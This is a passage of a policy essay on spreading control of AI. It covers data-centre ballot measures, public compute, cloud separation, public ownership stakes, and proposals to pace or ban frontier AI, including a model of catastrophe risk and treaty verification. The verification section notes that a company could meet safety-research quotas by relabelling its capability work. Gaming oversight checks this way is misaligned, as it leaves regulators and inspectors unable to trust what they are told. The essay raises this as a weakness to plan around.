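Voters used the same kind of power in the November ballot measures. Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports Ballotpedia's count, in which voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 contests that day. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In the other 13 contests where they favoured limits, they presumably rejected proposals that would have helped developers. Reports that 33 of 45 restrictive measures had passed came from a tracking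 website's less complete early count. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* explained the next morning that restrictions were ahead in six more contests and that five places had not reported any results.

*Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) reports 38 measures planned for the year, nine of which were advisory rather than binding. Citizens had put 31 of the 38 on the ballot by petition, so residents could often act without their council's support.

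A binding vote can decide how large a data centre may be and when a company may build it. Trenton, Ohio, banned data centres above 25 megawatts with 80% of the vote. A Kansas measure bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift the ban, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). But state law often protects projects that already have approval. Those with permits or under construction are expected to go ahead largely as planned, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

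Local bans have had little effect on the total supply of compute. More than 300 of them have delayed only three developments totaling 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, while companies expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. That comparison leaves out projects that companies never proposed because they expected a fight. Even so, a company blocked in one town can usually try another, and National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* cites early market commentary that operating sites are already becoming more valuable.

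A town can't easily use a permit to obtain a share of AI's wider benefits. Under US Supreme Court decisions going back to 1987, conditions on a building permit must relate to the project's effects and be roughly proportionate to them. A town can probably make a developer pay for a new road, but it would struggle to demand free use of the company's models. The votes also don't show what people want from those models. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that voters were mainly worried about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, not AI research.

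Restrictions can also hurt the places that adopt them. A lobbyist for the Data Center Coalition questioned how attractive Ohio would be to the industry, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. The state's Chamber of Commerce, a business group, says data centres supported 69,600 jobs there in 2025, including temporary construction jobs. If the investment moves to Indiana, Ohio loses tax revenue but the country as a whole doesn't. If every state adopted similar limits, AI would become scarcer and more expensive for everyone.

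### How much compute can governments buy?

Governments can also run data centres themselves. In January 2023 a US task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give researchers computing power and data. The National Science Foundation began a much smaller pilot a year later. It relied partly on companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million of technology and Microsoft pledged $20 million of cloud credits. In 2025 the foundation offered up to $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre.

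The EU has spent more through its supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, which had selected 19 AI Factories by October 2025. These centres give researchers and companies computing time, training and technical help, often free of charge for small firms. The EU and its members planned to spend about €10 billion on the factories and supercomputers from 2021 to 2027, or roughly €1.4 billion a year. That is less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies spend on AI infrastructure each year.

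Public projects also look small when measured in chips. JUPITER, the German machine that became Europe's most powerful supercomputer in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, or around 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion, partly from private investors, for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. If all five existed today, they would have around 2.5% of the world's AI chips. But companies are also adding chips, so the share would probably be smaller by the time the gigafactories opened.

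Proposals for a "CERN for AI" are more ambitious. CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that more than 20 countries fund together. The Centre for Future Generations has suggested that a European version would need roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, several times what CERN spends. Unlike CERN, which has no commercial rivals in building particle colliders, a public AI laboratory would have to compete for staff and chips with some of the richest companies in the world.

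Public compute can still help people who can't afford the market price, such as a university team testing whether a model discriminates. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* goes much further, proposing publicly funded models that would set a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice for companies to match. That would work only if customers could realistically switch to the public model. Switzerland has gone some way towards this. In September 2025, two universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on a public machine with about 10,000 Nvidia chips. It was useful for research and for Swiss languages, but far less capable than the best commercial models.

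Governments that invest in computing infrastructure risk wasting money. In 2012 the French state committed €75 million to each of two competing "sovereign cloud" companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy. Neither attracted enough customers, and their corporate partners soon took them over. Orange closed Cloudwatt in 2020. Research supercomputers are a safer investment because scientists already queue to use them, but AI chips age quickly, so a government that buys slowly may open a centre with outdated chips.

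Someone also has to decide who gets the computing time. A minister could favour companies in marginal constituencies or refuse a team that criticises the government. Expert panels and published criteria reduce this risk, though they favour applicants who are good at writing proposals.

### Equal terms, or separate companies

Rules for companies' own data centres could affect far more compute than any public purchase. Suppose a cloud company pays $2 an hour to run a chip and rents it to independent developers for $3, while its own model team in effect pays $2. A non-discrimination rule could make the company charge its own team $3 as well, but the extra dollar would stay within the company, so it would keep its cost advantage over the independent developers.

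Such rules work better on things that outsiders can check, such as contract terms, exit fees and a customer's place in the queue when chips run short. The EU's Data Act already makes cloud providers help customers move to a competitor. It is due to ban switching charges from January 2027, almost five years after the Commission proposed the law. Utility regulation would go further by letting officials set a fair price, as they do for electricity networks. A fair price is difficult to set when the product changes every year. If the price is too low, companies will build fewer data centres, and if it is too high, the rule achieves nothing.

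Equal-access rules can also be short-lived. Net neutrality rules, for example, require internet providers to treat all traffic alike. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) recalls critics' warnings that such rules would hold back broadband innovation. The US communications regulator adopted net neutrality rules in 2010, and a court struck most of them down in 2014. The regulator adopted stronger rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and another court struck them down in January 2025. Congress never passed a clear law to settle the question.

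Separating cloud companies from AI development removes their motive to discriminate against other developers, because a cloud company that made no models would want every developer as a customer. Congress tried something similar in 1906, when it banned railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because railways with coal mines could favour their own coal. Three years later the Supreme Court let railways carry coal from companies whose shares they owned, which defeated much of the purpose. A law on AI would need to cover shareholdings too. The FTC reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had put more than $20 billion into partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these deals required the developers to spend much of the money on their partner's cloud.

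Antitrust cases are slow. The US government sued AT&T in 1974, and the telephone company broke up in 1984. The government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and in September 2025 a judge ordered the company to share some data with rivals but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. A new case against a cloud company could easily last into the 2030s.

Separation has drawbacks even when it succeeds. Google designs its chips and models together, and two separate companies might do this less well. Independent developers could lose some of their largest investors. The income would also go to the same people at first, because shareholders in a company that splits normally receive shares in both parts.

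### Why one instrument may fail

Public bodies can support open-weight models by funding or using them. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests public investment in open-source models for health, education and financial literacy. Open models are cheap to obtain, and outsiders can examine them. But once a model is published, it can't be recalled, even if it turns out to be dangerous.

Lovén argued in April 2026 that open weights are necessary but not enough. If a government supports them without providing compute, anyone can inspect a model, but the owners of the chips still decide who can train a new one or run an existing one at scale. If it provides compute only for closed models, whoever runs the public facility becomes the gatekeeper, and the developer keeps control of the model. He sees similar weaknesses in small models that run on people's own devices, since someone else trained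 them, and in national AI programmes, which tend to buy from a favoured domestic company.

His stronger claim is that partial reforms can be worse than none, because companies adapt to the reforms in place and exploit the gaps. For example, a cloud company that gains business from free models might publish its own and win praise for openness, and politicians might then decide they had solved the problem.

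Lovén offers no data or formal model for this, and the stronger claim is doubtful as a general rule. Open-weight models have put pressure on prices without any large public compute programme, which has benefited their users. The weaker claim, that neither instrument can spread control by itself, is much more convincing.

He suggests tying the instruments together in their terms, so that a government can't easily adopt one without the other. For instance, a public facility could give free computing time only to teams that publish their models' weights. Apertus is a small example of this combination. The condition would be unwise for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, so it would need an exception, and somebody would have to decide when the exception applied. Lovén accepts that every instrument moves the risk of capture somewhere else, so the rules for allocating compute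 matter as much as the amount.

### Owning a share of the companies

None of these instruments sends money to households. A public stake could, but the amount depends on the size of the stake and the value of the companies. If the government owned 5% of companies worth $3 trillion, its stake would be worth $150 billion. Paying out 4% of that each year would come to $6 billion, or about $18 for each of 340 million people.

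| | Value of the companies | Public stake | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small stake | $3 trillion | 5% | 4% | $18 |
| Large stake | $3 trillion | 50% | 4% | $176 |
| Altman's proposal, if permanent | $16 trillion | 5% | 4% | $94 |
| Sanders's bill | $14 trillion | 50% | 5% | $1,029 |

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious plan on 18 June 2026. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% dividend from the resulting fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

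The estimate is probably too high for the early years. A $7 trillion fund with half the shares implies companies worth $14 trillion, which seems to include the full value of companies such as Google and Microsoft. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that mixed companies would have to separate their AI businesses so that only those were taxed. Anthropic, which is almost entirely an AI business, was worth $965 billion at the time, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). A fund holding half of Anthropic's shares would pay about $71 a person at the same 5%.

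The fund may also bring in little cash. It could not sell its shares, so it would depend on the companies' dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. If they paid dividends of 1% of their value, even a $7 trillion fund would bring in only about $206 a person. His office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but any household or public service that relied on the payments would still lose money.

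OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed a much smaller stake. Six large companies, including Nvidia and Google, would give the government 5% of their shares, worth about $800 billion. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, object that if the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and the rest gained 10% in value a year, the fund would run out after ten years. By then it would have raised about $1.4 trillion, or roughly $410 per person a year. They prefer a permanent fund, and they consider even Sanders's plan too small for the country's financial needs.

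Ownership also brings control. Under the Sanders bill, the president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would use the fund's votes to block company decisions they thought would hurt the public. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* stresses how much power this would give a small group. Norway's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a model, avoids the problem by never holding more than 10% of any company, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

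Governments can also acquire stakes without passing a law. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the administration took these stakes without approval from Congress, including about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It announced the Intel deal days after the president called on the company's chief executive to resign. In US Steel, the government holds a "golden share", which lets it veto some decisions. A policy analyst at the Cato Institute warned that the government can't be neutral between companies when it owns part of some of them. These deals are the best evidence that governments can acquire ownership quickly, but they also show why public ownership needs rules, and none of them pays households a dividend.

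A public stake could also make AI companies harder to regulate. Suppose a $7 trillion fund held shares in AI companies and paid out 5% of its value each year. A new safety rule that cut the companies' value by 10% would reduce each person's annual payment by $103, which would give voters a reason to oppose the rule. Americans might defend AI profits as Alaskans defended their oil dividend. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation.

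Investors could also demand a higher return, or build elsewhere, if they expected a government to take half of a successful company. The Sanders bill includes rules against moving offshore, but its one-time tax would also apply to every future company that crosses the sales threshold, so it is in effect permanent. A founder nearing $200 million in AI sales would have a strong reason to stop growing or sell. A 5% stake would have a much weaker effect. An ordinary tax on profits, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei has mentioned as a way to fund a basic income, would raise nothing from unprofitable companies, but it would avoid the problems of political control.

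### Would wider use help more?

The small stake in the table somewhat supports City Journal's preference for spreading AI over redistributing its gains. Few people would notice $18 a year, but the same $6 billion is more than three times what the EU and its members spend each year on AI Factories and supercomputers. It could also pay for training and technical help in schools, clinics and small businesses, where a lack of skills may be a bigger obstacle than the price of a chatbot. The loans that brought electricity to American farms show that public money can spread a technology faster when private companies already sell it elsewhere.

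Public spending to widen AI use is politically vulnerable, since voters are more likely to defend a cheque made out to them than a training budget. Wider use also leaves ownership unchanged. A small business that uses AI well may earn more and still depend on one supplier's terms. If AI mostly helps people do their jobs, that dependence may be acceptable, and cheap access will do more for them than a small dividend. If AI replaces many workers, access to a chatbot won't make up for a lost wage, and an ownership stake will cost far more once everyone can see that they need one.

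## Should AI development be slowed to give institutions time?

Setting up a public fund or a regulator takes years, and slower AI development would give governments more time before the largest effects arrive. The pace depends partly on how frontier developers choose to divide their compute between building stronger models, safety research and serving customers, and governments can change those choices by law.

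Scientists have slowed their own research before. In July 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories held off until a conference agreed on safety rules seven months later. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause training of models stronger than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no leading developer paused. The biologists had much less money at stake than the AI companies, and they were asking for a pause in their own field. In 2026, some calls to slow AI development came from inside the AI companies too.

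### From pacing to a ban

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) summarises its argument that slower progress could allow a year or two for research on controlling, understanding and testing models. Staff at AI companies also called for a slower pace in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

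Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted outside evaluators placed in AI companies first, then coordination within the industry and finally global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). That commitment doesn't itself slow AI development. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

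The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published more specific options in August:

- a temporary pause on stronger models, with all compute serving customers
- minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable
- a lag of about nine months on the models that companies use for their own AI research
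- a cap on the existential risk each company may create, such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in late September, goes much further. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill covers AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that officials would adjust every year. An earlier Senate bill set the threshold at 10^26, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. After that, they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's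 *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. But Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two different ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. Their press release, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds people across most domains. OpenAI's president has said that its Astra model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals human reasoning, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the "match or exceed" wording, a court might find that the ban already covered a released product.

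A safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who spoke only for himself, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Democrats to prioritize its main measures as soon as they take control of Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". President Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill is still in committee, and Trump could veto it.

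The bill's pause has no fixed length. The most recent big American financial regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, opened a year after Congress created it. If the new department also took a year to open and then four years to write its rules, the average for agencies in the 2009 review, the pause would last five years. Companies normally benefit from delay, but the pause would give them a strong reason to help finish the rules quickly. That pressure could produce weak rules, and a president who disliked the pause could end it early by approving a minimal set.

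### Limiting the risk or limiting the delay

A government that slows AI may want to promise both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe in any month. The deadline limits how many months late AI may reach each level of capability, so that a rival country doesn't take the lead. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to find out when a government can keep both promises.

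In the model, a lab divides a growing supply of compute among customers, capability research (building stronger models) and safety research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its monthly hazard is

hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S).

AI development carries danger both from each month a model is in use and from each gain in capability. Slowing down makes those gains come more slowly, but the lab then spends longer at each level of capability, so the monthly danger has more time to build up. Extra time is therefore reliably useful only if research adds enough to safety knowledge during it, and nobody knows how productive that research is.

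Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. The deadline allows 12 more months, for a total of 30. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. That would take at least 17.2 months with all compute devoted to safety. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2 ÷ 30), no policy could meet both the deadline and the hazard ceiling.

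Gan also describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. Compute quadruples in that year, so the lab needs only an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half, leaving the rest for safety.

| Lowest productivity the government can't rule out | Can it promise both? | Five-year value of AI services that customers lose |
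|---|---|---|
| Below 57% of the assumed level | No | Not applicable |
| Between 57% and 69% | Unknown | Unknown |
| 69% | Yes | 13% |
| 100% | Yes | 4.1% |

In both "yes" rows, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 8%. But in the 69% row, customers would receive no services for the first 30 months.

If safety research were half as productive as assumed, a lab obeying the ceiling would arrive 25 months late instead of 12. A rule that fixes how the lab divides its compute would keep the delay fixed, but the danger would rise. If safety research achieved nothing, one such rule, which sets minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, would increase the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

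These results follow from one group's judgments and are not forecasts. In surveys, AI researchers put the risk at 5% to 10%, far below 75%. Gan shows that a lower starting risk leaves the 57% and 69% thresholds unchanged if the ceiling falls in proportion, though it gives voters less reason to accept the downsides. He also assumes that the lab obeys, that compute keeps growing and that assessors can measure the hazard. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because nobody has a reliable way to tell a 1% monthly risk from a 3% one.

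### What could institutions do with a year or two?

Two years is much shorter than the 39 months the EU needed for its AI Act. The table shows how much longer the software tasks AI can complete would get during a 39-month legislative process if all progress stopped for part of that time and then resumed at the old rate.

| Length of the halt | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
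|---|---|---|
| None | 47-fold | 861-fold |
| One year | 14-fold | 108-fold |
| Two years | 4-fold | 13-fold |

A halt would help a great deal, but AI would still be much more capable when legislators finished than when they started. They would do better with quicker procedures, such as delegated acts and test institutes that are already running. Congress also has detailed AI bills to start from.

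The table probably overstates the benefit, because companies would keep adding chips during a halt. Under Gan's equations, a lab that paused for the first 12 months and then resumed spending half its compute on stronger models would reach the final milestone only about five months late. A government that wanted a full year's delay would also have to limit capability research after the pause.

Legislators might also waste the time. Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue quickly because markets were collapsing, and a pause would remove that kind of pressure. A pause with a published timetable for each rule would be harder to waste than one that ended after a year.

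Pausing model development would do little to change who owns the infrastructure, because companies could keep building data centres and signing long contracts. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have a separate bill that would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that its supporters also want to allow time for federal rules. But under this bill, the five companies that own most AI compute would keep the compute they have.

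### The race with China

The most common objection is that China would not slow down. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said in September, according to Roll Call.

There is a serious case for racing rather than slowing down. The United States has a real lead, since Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute, and a lead of a few months could matter much more once AI does most AI research. In Gan's scenario, the leader covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, so a rival four months behind would still be in the lower half when the leader finished. If an authoritarian government finished first, it could use its AI for surveillance, cyberattacks or military pressure, and democracies would have little say over the infrastructure they depended on. Supporters of racing can add that only a country with a lead has time to be careful. The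 AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped.

A related claim is that countries must drop safety rules to win the race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that this claim rests on three assumptions.

The first is that a lead lasts. Abiri, a law professor, points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is good evidence that American companies could not keep their methods to themselves. It is weaker evidence about a future in which AI speeds up AI research, because the same delay in months could then mean a much larger gap in capability. Rapid catching up is also a problem for supporters of a pause, because China could soon match American models if their development paused.

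Abiri also denies that rules slow AI development much. He cites a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental regulations generally have small effects on competitiveness. Requiring incident reports and safety tests may also have small effects, but a pause is meant to slow development, so this evidence doesn't apply to it.

His strongest argument is that arriving first may not make a country safer. A government that removes safeguards makes it easier for adversaries to get tools for disinformation and biological weapons. In the long run, it may also rush to deploy AI that nobody can control, in which case it gains nothing by being first. If the risk of losing control is anywhere near 75%, racing at full speed is a bad strategy even for someone who cares only about beating China, but if it is 1%, a small delay could be the greater danger.

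Abiri argues convincingly against abandoning ordinary safety rules, but doesn't show that the United States could safely stop alone for years. Based on the AI Futures Project's numbers, it could safely do so for about one year. The Sanders-Casar bill would require the government to seek international agreements, but its domestic pause could begin before any were reached. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause without such an agreement.

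### Could anyone check?

Sanders compares an AI agreement to the 1987 nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Boston 25 News. That treaty let inspectors watch missiles being destroyed and visit the bases that had held them. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy in secret, so inspectors would have to monitor chips and large data centres instead.

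A complete halt to training is easier to verify than most forms of pacing, though it costs more. An inspector can probably tell whether a data centre is training a large model or serving customers. It is harder to tell safety research from capability research, so a company could meet a required minimum share of safety research by relabelling its capability projects.

If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* addresses the difficulty of proving what a developer intended. It would treat unauthorised development that breaks the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would need to prove only that someone broke a limit. Governments would still have to let foreign inspectors near some of their most valuable computers, which neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to do.

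### What people would lose, and who would gain

Slowing AI development could delay medical discoveries. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If more capable AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about a million more deaths. A delay that reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, so whether to slow development depends mostly on whether a delay would reduce that risk. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible has good reason to object to a delay.

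The Sanders-Casar bill would not stop all medical AI. People could keep using released models, and some specialised tools, such as the protein-shape predictor AlphaFold 2, are far below the threshold. Hospitals also have much to learn about existing models. The economic cost would be more immediate for companies that had borrowed to build data centres and expected to pay for them with revenue from stronger models.

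During a pause, the largest AI companies could lose their lead over foreign rivals but gain an advantage at home. They could keep selling their current models while no American start-up could train a better one, and they would save the cost of training. However, open-weight models from China would soon catch up. Rules on fair access and prices during the pause could limit the advantage at home.

Some critics reject the focus on superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein argues that the danger comes from the people who control AI, not the software. Existing systems can help a government watch its citizens or an employer monitor its staff, and a pause on stronger models would not stop those uses.

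### A slowdown agreed among companies

A voluntary agreement could take effect much sooner than a law. But it would not be democratic by the standard used here, because voters could not remove the executives who set the pace, and a company could leave at any time. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, wants companies to immediately stop training new frontier models while governments negotiate with China. He also thinks democratic government, not the industry, should set the agenda.

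Competition law could also block an agreement among AI companies to slow down. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. An agreement to train weaker models might have a better purpose, but it would also be a deal among rivals to hold back their products. Governments can permit such deals under supervision. In 2020 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic with some protection from antitrust claims. An AI agreement could work the same way, with published terms, an expiry date and a vote in Congress before any renewal.

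The biologists' decision to pause their own work also led to a public decision about whether it could continue in one city. In 1976 the elected council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the new DNA experiments at Harvard and asked a panel of residents to study them. The panel recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977, seven months after the halt began.

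Elected leaders may also choose speed. Trump's refusal to slow AI has more democratic authority than an agreement among chief executives, even if the executives are right about the danger.
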